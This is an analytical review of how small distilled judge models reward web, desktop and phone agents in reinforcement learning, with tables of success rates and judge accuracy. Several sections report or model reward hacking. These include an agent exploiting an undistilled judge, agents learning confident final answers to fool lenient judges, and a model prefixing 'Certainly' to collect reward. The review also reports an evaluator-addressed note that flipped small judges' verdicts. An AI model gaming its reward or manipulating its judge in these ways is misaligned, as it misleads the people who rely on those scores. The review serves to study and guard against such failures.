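The agent, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, has 4 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it to imitate 412 successful attempts by a much larger open model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. They tested it on WebVoyager (general tasks on 15 popular websites), Online-Mind2Web, and DeepShop (finding products that meet several conditions at once). The table gives success rates in percent.

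| | WebVoyager (595 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) | DeepShop (150 tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| After imitation | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 judge | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, distilled judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| Difference between judges | −5.2 | +0.3 | +4.7 | −0.1 |
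| 95% margin on the difference | ±5.1 | ±7.5 | ±10.7 | ±4.7 |

The margins in the last row treat each task as an independent trial. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ on n tasks, the margin is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

The WebVoyager difference is just outside its margin of error. But with three benchmarks, there is about a 14% chance that at least one would show a difference this large even if the judges were equally good.

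The average gives each DeepShop task about four times the weight of a WebVoyager task. With every task weighted equally, the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as its judge completed 70.6% of the tasks (738 of 1,045), and the agent trained with the small judge completed 68.4% (715). The gap is 2.2 points, with a margin of about 4 points, so using the small judge may have lowered the agent's score by a few points or not at all. Even at the bottom of the average's margin, the small judge would have produced about 70% of the improvement that GPT-4.1 did.

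These margins don't include differences between training runs, which would produce somewhat different agents even with the same judge. Yang and colleagues don't report any repeat runs. In their other experiments, changing only the maximum length of the agent's practice attempts lowered the WebVoyager score by 3.5 to 7.4 points, so a gap of 5 points might have little to do with the judge.

The two agents may also have had unequal training. The GPT-4.1 agent trained for 90 iterations with a limit of 15 steps per attempt, then for 50 more with a limit of 30. The paper doesn't say whether the other agent had the second stage. If it didn't, the fairer comparison is with a GPT-4.1 agent that also had only 15-step training. That agent averaged 66.1%, 2.2 points less than the agent with the small judge. Any such difference in training probably made the small judge look worse than it was.

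The larger concern is that the models used for scoring may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4.1. GPT-4o scored WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini scored Online-Mind2Web. Neither was the training judge, but both come from the same company as GPT-4.1. If both agents had learned to fail in ways that these models count as success, both scores would be too high and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

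Scoring errors can also hide part of a real difference. If the scoring model accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures from both agents, a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.5. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 attempts scored as failures and found that 51 were due to problems such as blocked pages and CAPTCHAs. They don't report a similar check of attempts scored as successes, which is where false positives would be.

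### Training with an undistilled judge

The third agent's judge was Qwen3-VL-8B with no training on GPT-4.1's verdicts. This agent's training reward rose higher than the other two agents' did, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was substantially lower. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking. They show the result as curves and don't describe what the agent did to get the higher reward.

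The low success rate is stronger evidence of reward hacking than the high reward, which a lenient judge can produce without any hacking. For example, if an agent succeeds half the time and the judge accepts every success and 40% of failures, the average reward is 0.7 before any training.

This pattern can have causes other than a bad judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers updated the agent three times on each batch of attempts instead of twice, and the training reward stayed high while success peaked early and then declined. They attribute this to reusing old data too much. But in the comparison of judges, the judge seems to be the only thing that changed, so it is the most likely explanation.

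GPT-4.1 scored the success curves in this comparison. The agent with the undistilled judge was therefore producing attempts that Qwen3-VL-8B accepted and GPT-4.1 rejected. The distilled judge had learned to imitate GPT-4.1, so its agent was trained on rewards close to the scores used to evaluate it. The final benchmark scores came from other models and are a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't give them for the third agent.

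The distilled judge also has 8 billion parameters, so small size alone can't explain the failure. Distillation seems to have turned a judge that was unsafe to train on into a usable one. Size may still matter in other settings. In an experiment on programming tasks that Gupta and Joshi describe, the best reward was 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model checked the answers and 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model did.

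### One wrong verdict in a group of five

Yang and colleagues train their agents with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i has reward rᵢ in a group of G attempts, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. The update encourages attempts with positive advantages and discourages those with negative ones.

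Yang and colleagues use groups of five attempts and discard any group whose rewards are all equal. If one attempt succeeds and four fail, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the success has an advantage of +2 and each failure has one of −0.5.

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on the rest of the group:

| True outcomes | Judge's mistake | Advantages with correct verdicts | Advantages with the mistake |
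|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures | Accepts one | Group discarded | Accepted failure +2, others −0.5 |
| 1 success, 4 failures | Also accepts one failure | Success +2, failures −0.5 | Both accepted attempts +1.22, others −0.82 |
| 1 success, 4 failures | Rejects the success | Success +2, failures −0.5 | Group discarded |
| 5 successes | Rejects one | Group discarded | Rejected success −2, others +0.5 |

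In the first row, the failure the judge accepted gets the same +2 as a lone real success, even though correct verdicts would have removed the group from training. False positives therefore have the most effect on tasks the agent can't yet do.

Such groups can be common. If a judge accepts 10% of failures at random, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of accepting at least one of five failed attempts. These groups also take the place of useful ones, because each iteration stops collecting attempts once it has 48 groups with mixed rewards. If the agent always failed on half of its tasks and succeeded 40% of the time on the other half, about 15 of the 48 groups collected with this judge would come from tasks on which the agent never succeeded.

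The last row shows that false negatives can also harm training. When an agent nearly always succeeds at a task, a wrongly rejected attempt gets −2, and the update pushes the agent away from actions that worked. This matters more late in training, when the agent has mastered many of its tasks.

### Errors that mostly slow learning

Random mistakes by the judge tend to cancel out. If the judge is equally likely to accept any failed attempt at a task, the +2 will fall on different kinds of failure, and no one kind will be favored over many groups.

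Li and colleagues' formula gives an agent with true success rate p an expected reward of f + (t − f)p, where t and f are the shares of successes and failures that the judge accepts. If both shares stay constant and t is greater than f, the judge's errors shrink the difference in expected reward between success and failure, but the agent can still raise its expected reward only by succeeding more often.

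Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, make a similar argument for GRPO. They show that the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

(t − f)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. If t = 0.9, f = 0.2 and the agent succeeds 40% of the time, the difference is 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect judge. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the difference is 1.58 instead of 3.33. The same judge therefore loses about a third of the signal in the first case and more than half in the second, so random errors should slow an agent most at the beginning.

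In their mathematical model, if t is above f, an agent eventually becomes as good as it would with perfect verdicts. If t equals f, it drifts without improving, and if t is below f, it gets worse. The researchers tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose or fell in line with the theory.

Training time is limited, so slower learning can still produce a worse agent. Gupta and Joshi report that when t − f was 0.3 in these experiments, the final score was 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same ordering with fewer errors. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with correct rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives, and 46.8% with 10% false positives. Since t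 − f is 0.9 in both noisy cases, the final score depends on more than t − f.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, close to the 75.9% it scored with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

If GPT-4.1's verdicts count as correct, t − f for OpenWebRL-Judge-8B is between 0.75 and 0.85. The two judges disagreed on 51 of 500 test attempts, and the range covers every possible split of those disagreements between wrongly passed and wrongly failed attempts. If the disagreements were random, the theory would predict slightly slower learning and a similar final agent, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues found.

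### Errors the agent can learn to cause

The argument changes if f depends on something the agent controls. Judges often treat an agent's own claims as true. Suppose one accepts 30% of failures that end with a confident answer, but only 5% of those that end with an admission of trouble. If one failure in five ends confidently at first, f is 10%. If the agent then learns to end every attempt confidently, f rises to 30%.

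With t = 0.9 and a true success rate of 40%, the expected reward rises from 0.42 to 0.54, although the agent completes no more tasks. To gain as much reward by completing more tasks, it would have to raise its true success rate from 40% to 55%. Changing the tone of the final answer is probably much easier. OpenWebRL's rules may strengthen this incentive, because an attempt without a final answer automatically gets no reward.

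A test of the judge before training might not reveal this problem, because f would be 10%, the same as for a judge with harmless random errors. Egashira and colleagues found a case in their arithmetic experiments where the error rate was even more misleading. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. A second accepted near misses on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start. It still produced a worse model, apparently because its errors pushed the model steadily in one direction.

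To predict the effect of an error, they measure its "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that outputs containing the feature the checker wrongly rewards would have with correct verdicts. If the feature is common and its conditional advantage is negative, training tends to collapse. If the conditional advantage is positive, the model usually improves for a while and then stops. For example, rewarding any output that contained the word "Certainly" led to a plateau at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. The model put the word at the start of its answer and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic.

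The same analysis applies to the earlier cereal example, in which a judge that accepts any full cart rewards two purchases and three unfinished attempts. If the verdicts were correct, the advantages of these five attempts would average about +0.35. This suggests that the agent would learn to fill the cart reliably but then plateau without learning to check out. This prediction is speculative because Egashira and colleagues studied arithmetic, not shopping.

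A systematic error leads to reward hacking only if the agent produces the rewarded behavior often enough to learn it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in tests of computer programs and found that close to half of the reward they leaked went to code that was actually wrong. In the training that Gupta and Joshi describe, leaky tests of this kind inflated the reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other tests almost unchanged, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps.

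The stable run that Yang and colleagues report could also be luck. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 otherwise similar runs on mathematics problems, mostly by submitting empty answers. If OpenWebRL-Judge-8B had a similar weakness, a single run would still have had an even chance of being stable. The result is encouraging, but several more runs would be needed to show that the judge is safe to train on.

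### Results from *SEAgent* and *CODA*

In *SEAgent*, Sun and colleagues used their distilled 7-billion-parameter judge, the World State Model, to train an agent on unfamiliar desktop software. OSWorld's rule-based checks scored the agent, so its results don't depend on another model's judgment. The table shows success rates on tasks in VS Code, a code editor.

| Judge | Training method | Success rate |
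|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 13.0% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Imitation of approved actions | 10.1% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GRPO | 11.6% |
| World State Model | Imitation of approved actions | 23.2% |
| World State Model | GRPO | 34.8% |
| World State Model | GRPO, plus a penalty for copying bad actions | 37.7% |

The untrained judge was ten times the size of the World State Model, but training an agent on its verdicts didn't help. The percentages are consistent with 23 tasks attempted three times each, so the two GRPO agents succeeded on 8 and 24 of 69 attempts. That difference is large, even for such a small test.

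The noise argument may explain the untrained judge's result. When the judge read every screenshot of attempts on office and professional software, 25.6% of the attempts it accepted had actually succeeded, compared with 23.4% of those it rejected. Its t and f must therefore have been almost equal, which leaves the agent almost nothing to learn from.

The World State Model judges individual actions as well as whole attempts, and these agents learn from both. After an action is approved, the agents propose several actions for the same step and get more reward for those that resemble the approved one.

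Sun and colleagues also tested the judge as an ordinary outcome reward model, using only its yes-or-no verdict on each whole attempt. They combined it with the training methods of DigiRL and WebRL, replacing WebRL's own reward model. When they trained a separate agent for each of five programs, both methods raised the average success rate from 11.3% to 21.8%. *SEAgent*'s own method, which uses the judge's marks for individual actions, reached 32.2%. A small judge's verdicts on whole attempts were therefore enough to nearly double the success rate, though the more detailed feedback seems to have helped further.

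The final *SEAgent* system combined what the separate agents had learned into one agent, which reached 34.5%. The experiment shows that distillation made a small model useful for training. Sun and colleagues didn't train an agent with GPT-4o, the World State Model's teacher, as the judge, so we don't know whether the teacher would have produced a better agent.

The training method mattered as well as the judge, so a weak agent doesn't always mean the judge was poor. With the World State Model, GRPO beat imitation by more than 11 points. Yang and colleagues found a larger gap. When they trained a web agent only to imitate its own accepted attempts, its success rate eventually fell below 30%, while GRPO took the same starting agent above 50%.

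In *CODA*, Sun and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter planner to direct a fixed 7-billion-parameter model that clicks and types. Their judging system was built around a distilled 72-billion-parameter model, so it wasn't small. They first trained a separate planner for each of four scientific programs, and these averaged 14.4% on ScienceBoard. A single planner that learned from the successful attempts of all four reached 21.0%. The original planner model scored 7.6%, but part of the gain may come from adding the second model. The paper doesn't compare agents trained with different judges, so it adds little evidence on whether a small judge is good enough.

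### A fixed judge and a changing agent

The values of t and f can also change because the agent changes. In Yang and colleagues' main run, the average length of an attempt at Online-Mind2Web fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9 over the first 80 iterations. The agent also wrote more often about obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, and more often checked its results against the user's conditions. A judge trained on early attempts would have seen few that resembled these later ones.

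OpenWebRL-Judge-8B had some protection against becoming less reliable, since the researchers describe its training attempts as diverse. However, they report only one agreement figure for all 500 test attempts, which could hide lower agreement on the later ones. Separate figures for the early and late attempts would show whether agreement fell.

There is some evidence of such declines outside web tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that checked answers without seeing the correct solution. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the checker caught fell from 68% to 17%. In a study of medical answers, a weak judge gave credit for points the answers hadn't really covered. The share of newly credited points that didn't deserve credit grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, so a small judge may need closer monitoring than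 its teacher.

One response is to retrain the judge on attempts that fool it. Gupta and Joshi report a study of mathematics problems in which researchers searched for short pieces of text that the judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned it to reject them. Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge did not recur. But a new search found other text that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. One round of retraining may therefore be enough for one training run, but the judge can still be fooled.

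The web and computer-use projects described here did not retrain their judges in this way. WebRL kept its reward model fixed for eight phases, and neither *SEAgent* nor OpenWebRL describes updating the judge during training. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, say that researchers have audited how agents' work is checked but have not yet studied those checks in training. Yang and colleagues have at least begun to do so by comparing three judges.

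A developer could start by having GPT-4.1 judge 100 of the small judge's most recently accepted attempts every ten iterations. Over 90 iterations this would take 900 verdicts, compared with the 12,500 used to train the small judge. If GPT-4.1 began rejecting more of these attempts, the developer could add the rejected ones to the small judge's training data and update it. This would catch mistakes that only the small judge makes, but to find those it shares with GPT-4.1, the developer would need people or rule-based checks to review some of the attempts.

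Another option is to use better verdicts for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tried switching to a perfect checker at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the harm from errors that had caused a plateau, but errors that had caused a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct work. Most web tasks have no perfect checker, and it isn't known whether occasional verdicts from a stronger but imperfect judge would work as well.

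Updating the judge is easier with some training methods than others. GRPO compares attempts from the same group, so the developer can replace the judge between iterations without mixing old and new verdicts. WebRL stores accepted attempts and trains on them again in later phases. If its judge changed, the developer would need to judge the stored attempts again, or the agent would keep learning from the old judge's mistakes.

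## How do small judges fare on unfamiliar websites?

OpenWebRL-Judge-8B is about as accurate as GPT-4o on *AgentRewardBench*, even though the agents and most of the websites there differ from those in the judge's training data. But most such tests change the website, task and agent at once, so it isn't clear how much an unfamiliar website alone affects accuracy.

### What can be unfamiliar

A website may be absent from the judge's training data and have its own layout and way of confirming an order. The task may be of a new kind, such as filling in a form rather than finding a product. A new agent may record its actions in another format and make different mistakes. The platform may change from a browser to a phone, or a website in the training data may be redesigned.

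Benchmarks also define success differently. Under WebJudge's prompt for Online-Mind2Web, an agent that runs the right search succeeds even if it finds nothing. The general prompt that Xue and colleagues used for *AgentRewardBench* omits this rule. A small judge that learned one benchmark's definition could therefore misjudge tasks from another, even if it read every page correctly.

The table lists what each test changed, compared with the judge's training data.

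| Judge and test | Sites or programs | Tasks | Agents | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL's reward model on WebArena-Lite | Same | New | Not reported | Same |
| WebJudge-7B on held-out agents | Same | Probably the same | New | Same |
| World State Model on office and professional software | New | New | Same | Same |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B on *AgentRewardBench* | Mostly new | New | New | Same |
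| WebJudge-7B on *AgentRewardBench* | Mostly new | New | New | Same |
| WebJudge-7B on phone tasks | New | New | New | New |

None of these tests compares a site before and after a redesign. The World State Model's test comes closest to changing the site alone, because the same two agents produced the training and test attempts. The model's precision on unfamiliar programs was only about a point below GPT-4o's. But these were desktop programs, and the tasks changed along with them. A cleaner test would have one agent do the same task, such as buying the cheapest cereal, on a shop site from the judge's training data and on a site outside it.

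### OpenWebRL's judges on *AgentRewardBench*

Yang and colleagues trained their judges on attempts made on live websites. *AgentRewardBench* consists mostly of attempts on self-hosted sites and business software, with verdicts from human experts. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that every judge read the same 1,106 attempts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Failures accepted |
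|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 68.1% | 80.3% | 73.7% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7% | 12% |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | 72.8% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 10% |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-4B | 73.2% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 9% |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o throughout | 73.7% | 71.2% | 72.4% | 9% |
| WebJudge-7B, with GPT-4o giving the verdict | 75.7% | 58.0% | 65.6% | 7% |

GPT-4o with a simple prompt has higher overall F1 and recall than Yang and colleagues' 8B judge, so their claim that the 8B judge is best on both is true only among judges designed for web agents. The two were nearly tied in total mistakes, with about 161 for the 8B judge and about 169 for GPT-4o. The 8B judge made about 30 fewer false positives, which probably makes it the slightly better source of rewards.

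The 8B judge's F1 was 92.1% against GPT-4.1's labels and 19 points lower on *AgentRewardBench*. A lower success rate accounts for roughly half of that drop. Agents succeeded on only 27% of the attempts in *AgentRewardBench*, compared with around 65% in the earlier test, and F1 tends to be lower when successes are rare. If 65% of the attempts had succeeded and the judge had accepted the same shares of successes and failures, its F1 would have been about 82%. The rest of the drop could come from the unfamiliar data, from comparing the judge with human experts when it had learned to imitate GPT-4.1, or both.

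Precision also varies between the five environments. The number of successes in each, worked out from the published recall figures, is in brackets.

| Judge | Assistant-Bench (8) | VisualWeb-Arena (79) | WebArena (119) | WorkArena (37) | WorkArena++ (52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 77.8% | 60.7% | 69.9% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | 80.0% | 67.0% | 73.5% | 82.9% | 74.2% |
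| OpenWebRL-Judge-4B | 75.0% | 62.2% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 70.0% |
| WebJudge-7B, with GPT-4o | 80.0% | 66.7% | 77.5% | 100.0% | 70.0% |

The 8B judge is more precise than GPT-4o everywhere except WorkArena, where it is 11 points less precise. Unfamiliar software is a poor explanation for that result, because the 8B judge is 15 points more precise than GPT-4o on WorkArena++, which uses the same business software. The WorkArena gap also comes from only about five attempts, since the 8B judge accepted six or seven failures and GPT-4o accepted one or two. AssistantBench has too few successes for its column to mean much. For example, WebJudge-7B's 80% is four correct acceptances out of five.

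### Missing feedback and converted actions

On *AgentRewardBench*, OpenWebRL-Judge-8B also lacked the browser messages that followed each action in its training data. The benchmark's trajectories contain only partial substitutes, such as URL changes, error messages and fragments of accessibility trees.

Yang and colleagues found that agents trained without these messages scored 5 to 8 points lower on the three benchmarks, but they didn't test how much the judge depends on the messages. Removing them could hurt the judge less because it also has screenshots, but if a click fails silently on an early page, the message may be the only sign of it.

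The researchers also had to translate other agents' actions into their own 13-action format, and some had no exact equivalent. In the earlier example of the drive to Schenley Park, the agent displayed the travel time but reported the task as impossible. In OpenWebRL's format, the only action for ending an attempt is submitting a final answer. If the translation turned the agent's report into an ordinary answer, it would have removed the main evidence of failure. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers handled such cases.

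For these reasons, Yang and colleagues consider the scores a lower bound on the judge's performance. This is reasonable for a developer who uses OpenWebRL's browser software on new websites, because the messages and action format would stay the same. A developer judging a different agent would have the same missing messages and imperfect translations, so for them the scores are closer to an ordinary estimate. They could still be too high if the new agent's failures are harder to recognize.

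### WebJudge-7B misses more successes

The WebJudge results come close to isolating the small model's part in the system. The two versions tested on *AgentRewardBench* differed in whether GPT-4o or WebJudge-7B chose the screenshots. GPT-4o listed the requirements and gave the verdict in both.

With the small model choosing, recall fell from 71.2% to 58.0%, with drops from 82% to 72% on WebArena, from 76% to 58% on VisualWebArena, and from 46% to 27% on WorkArena++. Precision rose by two points, but overall agreement with the experts fell from about 85.5% to 83.8%.

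On Online-Mind2Web, the source of its training screenshots, WebJudge-7B had instead raised agreement by 1.3 points. That comparison also used o4-mini rather than GPT-4o for the verdicts. Still, the simplest explanation is that WebJudge-7B is worse at recognizing important screenshots on unfamiliar sites. If it gives the confirmation page a relevance score of 2 out of 5, the system discards that page, and GPT-4o may conclude that the agent never finished. Xue and colleagues don't report which screenshots WebJudge-7B discarded, so this is a guess.

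### From websites to phones

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, published in August 2026, makes the largest change of setting, from websites to Android apps. It covers 931 attempts by four agents at 289 tasks in 59 apps, and about half of the attempts succeeded. It tests 30 judges, which combine six prompting methods with five large models. Their agreement with human labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

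WebJudge-7B scored 76.3%, just below all of them. GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots reached 90.8%. The paper describes WebJudge-7B as fine-tuned on web trajectories, so the switch to phones may explain its lower score, but there are several other possible causes.

The WebJudge procedure accounts for little of the gap. GPT-5-mini scored 87.6% when it carried out all three stages of the procedure, about three points lower than with the simple prompt. That score is close to WebJudge's accuracy on websites, so the procedure seems to transfer well to phones when a capable model runs it.

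Replacing GPT-5-mini with WebJudge-7B lowered the score by another 11 points. Part of this drop is probably due to the older model family, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger relative of WebJudge-7B's base model, scored 85.7% with the simple prompt, five points below GPT-5-mini. The remaining six points or so could come from WebJudge-7B's small size, its lack of phone training, or its use for a job it wasn't trained to do.

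The pattern of errors points toward the last of these. WebJudge-7B was trained only to summarize and rate screenshots, but in this test it apparently gave the verdicts too. The published figures imply that it accepted about 93% of successes and 42% of failures. On *AgentRewardBench*, where GPT-4o gave the verdicts, the system accepted 58% of successes and 7% of failures. A change of platform could make a judge less accurate, but it would be unlikely to also make a strict judge lenient. A fairer test of WebJudge-7B on phones would have it select the screenshots and GPT-5-mini give the verdicts.

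The same researchers also tested whether a judge's accuracy affects training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with four sources of reward and scored the results with rule-based checks.

| Source of reward | Accuracy on these tasks | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

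A few points of lost accuracy in a new setting could therefore cause serious problems. However, each source appears to have had only one training run, and the rule-based checks had an advantage because they also scored the test. The comparison is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the differences.

### WebRL's reward model beyond its five sites

WebRL's reward model was trained on attempts from only five self-hosted websites, an especially narrow range, and both of Qi and colleagues' accuracy tests used agents working on those same sites. Its accuracy of about 80% therefore applies to new tasks on familiar sites. The model also reads only the HTML of the final page, a limitation that more training on the same input can't fix.

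For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel Thursday's dentist appointment and report the cancellation fee. The appointment page lists the $25 fee, but after the agent cancels, the clinic's website returns to a calendar with nothing on Thursday.

An empty Thursday on the calendar suggests that the cancellation worked, unless the calendar is showing a different week. But if two agents take the same actions and one answers $25 while the other answers $15, the reward model's inputs differ only in that number and contain no evidence about which is right.

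A small judge trained on WebArena might sometimes grade attempts there using memorized answers. The sites' contents stay fixed, and thousands of training attempts involve the same shops, orders and users. If many successful attempts gave the same total for a customer's orders, the judge could learn that total without seeing the page that shows it. No one has tested whether this happens, but if it does, the judge's accuracy on WebArena would overstate its accuracy on an unfamiliar website, such as a clinic's.

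The phone study gives some idea of how much earlier pages help. Giving models up to 48 screenshots instead of only the final one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. The last page was often enough, since even the weakest of the four models tested this way reached 80.5% with it alone. WebRL's reward model may lose more on live websites, because it can't see pictures and a long page of search results could alone exceed the length limit on its training examples.

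### How a judge can fail on a new site

Websites and apps differ in how they show that an action is complete. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports 48 attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong when using GPT-5-mini. In 9 of them, the judges failed to recognize what success looked like. One task was to start chatting in a messaging app. The agent opened a new conversation, which counted as success, but the judges expected it to send a message.

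The judges also made the opposite error, accepting an attempt that had failed. An agent had to create a note in a text editor called Markor. The right file name and text were on the screen, but the agent had never saved the file. Many apps save notes automatically, so the text alone doesn't show whether the task is finished. Judging the attempt correctly requires knowing how Markor works or recognizing the sign of an unsaved draft.

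These failures were measured in large prompted judges working on phone tasks. Small distilled judges probably have more trouble with unfamiliar conventions, since they encode knowledge of fewer apps and websites. This is an inference, because neither Yang and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues sort their small models' errors by cause.

A judge that can't interpret a page may also rely more on the agent's own account. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a user asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent listed cars "near Kentwood" that were actually in Wisconsin and California. To catch this, a judge has to find the locations on the page and know that they are far from Kentwood. Several studies have measured how much judges trust such claims, but none of the tests above measures whether that trust grows on unfamiliar sites.

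Related evidence suggests that some small judges are easily influenced by text. Subramanian took incorrect written answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 77% of the correct verdicts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, 32% of those from Kev-4B, and about 2% of those from GPT-5.6. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because decision models ranged from 0% to 49%. The experiment didn't involve websites, but a page on an unfamiliar site or an agent's final answer could contain similar text.

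The judge can also miss relevant content on long pages. For the *AgentRewardBench* comparison, Subramanian cut each final page's accessibility tree to 12,000 characters. If the relevant product appeared after the cutoff, the judge never saw it. The paper doesn't measure how often this happened.

Keeping the whole page may not help a small model much. In a separate test with long documents, Kev-4B chose the better of two answers 78% of the time with about 4,000 tokens of input, but only 59% with about 8,000. GPT-5.6 stayed above 80% at both lengths. Jev and pplx-decider, two stronger decision models, handled long inputs better than Kev-4B but still scored more than 10 points below GPT-5.6 over the whole test.

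### Training on more varied sites

The obvious remedy is to label attempts from more websites, and the results for OS-Shepherd-9B are mildly encouraging. Sun and colleagues trained it on several platforms, and it also became stricter on WebArena, whose tasks were not in its training data. But that data was both much larger and more varied, so the benefit of variety alone is unknown.

OpenWebRL's data probably covers popular sites much better than obscure ones. When Yang and colleagues selected tasks for training their agents, they removed those from little-used or unstable websites. Their software can also blacklist sites that repeatedly fail to load or block automated browsers. If the attempts used to train the judge came from the same pool of tasks, it has seen few of the sites where help would be most useful. Online-Mind2Web's 136 websites are also popular, so good results on them are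 weak evidence of how well a judge would do on a small local clinic's site.

A developer could fairly easily test whether training on a wider variety of websites helps. They could train one judge on 10,000 attempts from 20 websites and another on 10,000 attempts from 500, then compare the two on websites neither had seen. Both judges need the same number of attempts, because otherwise the second might do better just from having more labels.

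### Testing on held-out sites

Some researchers already hold out websites when they test agents. *OpAgent* (2026) used 87 websites and user requests that were not in its training data. On these, the agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 1.55 points higher on average than the baseline model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. This suggests that an agent can apply what it learned in training to new sites. The experiment doesn't test whether the judge works on new sites, because the judge gave its rewards on the training sites.

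The phone study offers indirect evidence about how judges perform on unfamiliar apps. The researchers picked the most accurate of 30 prompted judges on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each benchmark. The chosen judge was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge for the held-out benchmark, and never more than 4.5 points less accurate. A developer can therefore be reasonably confident that a prompted judge chosen on familiar apps will also do well on unfamiliar ones. The same may not be true of fine-tuned judges, which could have learned details of particular apps.

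Another option is to label a small sample from the new setting. *StructAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long computer tasks, used Qwen3.5-27B with a WebJudge-style procedure to score web attempts. It first compared this judge's verdicts with human ones on 150 attempts. They agreed on 129, and the judge gave 7 false positives and 14 false negatives.

That sample gives an accuracy of 86%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The sample is large enough to detect a judge that fails badly but too small to compare individual websites, because the margin would be about 12 points with only 30 attempts from one site. A developer with few labels might do better to combine many unfamiliar sites into one test than to measure each separately.

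A labeled sample can also show whether the judge needs a different threshold. On Subramanian's *AgentRewardBench* sample, Kev-4B accepted 88% of successes, but its precision was only 65%. Raising the threshold brought its precision to 82%, close to GPT-5.6's, but Kev-4B then accepted only 29% of successes, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6.

### Asking a larger judge when uncertain

A small judge could also handle the easy attempts and send uncertain ones to a larger model. Subramanian tested this on written answers, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the larger judge. On LLMBar, a test of whether answers follow instructions, pplx-decider sent 17% of cases to Opus 5.5, and the combined system matched Opus 5.5's accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, which tests harder questions of correctness, pplx-decider sent 41% of cases, and the combined system reached 91.5%, compared with 94.4% for Opus 5.5 alone.

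The method depends on the small judge identifying cases it might get wrong. Kev-4B was much worse at this, and had to hand off 80% of the LLMBar cases to another judge to reach 91.0%. Even a stronger model can fail to hand off cases when it should. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, Jev handed off none and stayed at 82.0%, while Opus 5.5 scored 90.5%.

Subramanian didn't test this on web attempts, and it may work least well on unfamiliar websites. A judge that treats every note as automatically saved would accept the unsaved Markor file with high confidence, so the file would never reach the larger model. Asking a judge for its confidence doesn't seem to help either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, the models reported high confidence in at least 95% of their verdicts and low confidence in none.

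Disagreement between judges was more informative. Counting a phone attempt as successful when at least three of the six GPT-5-mini methods accepted it gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. A small judge could similarly evaluate an attempt several times, using different screenshots each time, and pass it on if the verdicts differed.

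On a new website, comparing the small judge with the larger one may initially be safer than relying on the small judge's confidence. A developer could send the first 50 attempts on each new site to both judges, then use the small judge alone only if the two usually agree. If they agreed on 90% of those attempts, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Both judges might still misunderstand the site in the same way, so a person would need to check some of the attempts on which they agree.

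## What does a small judge save, and what are the alternatives?

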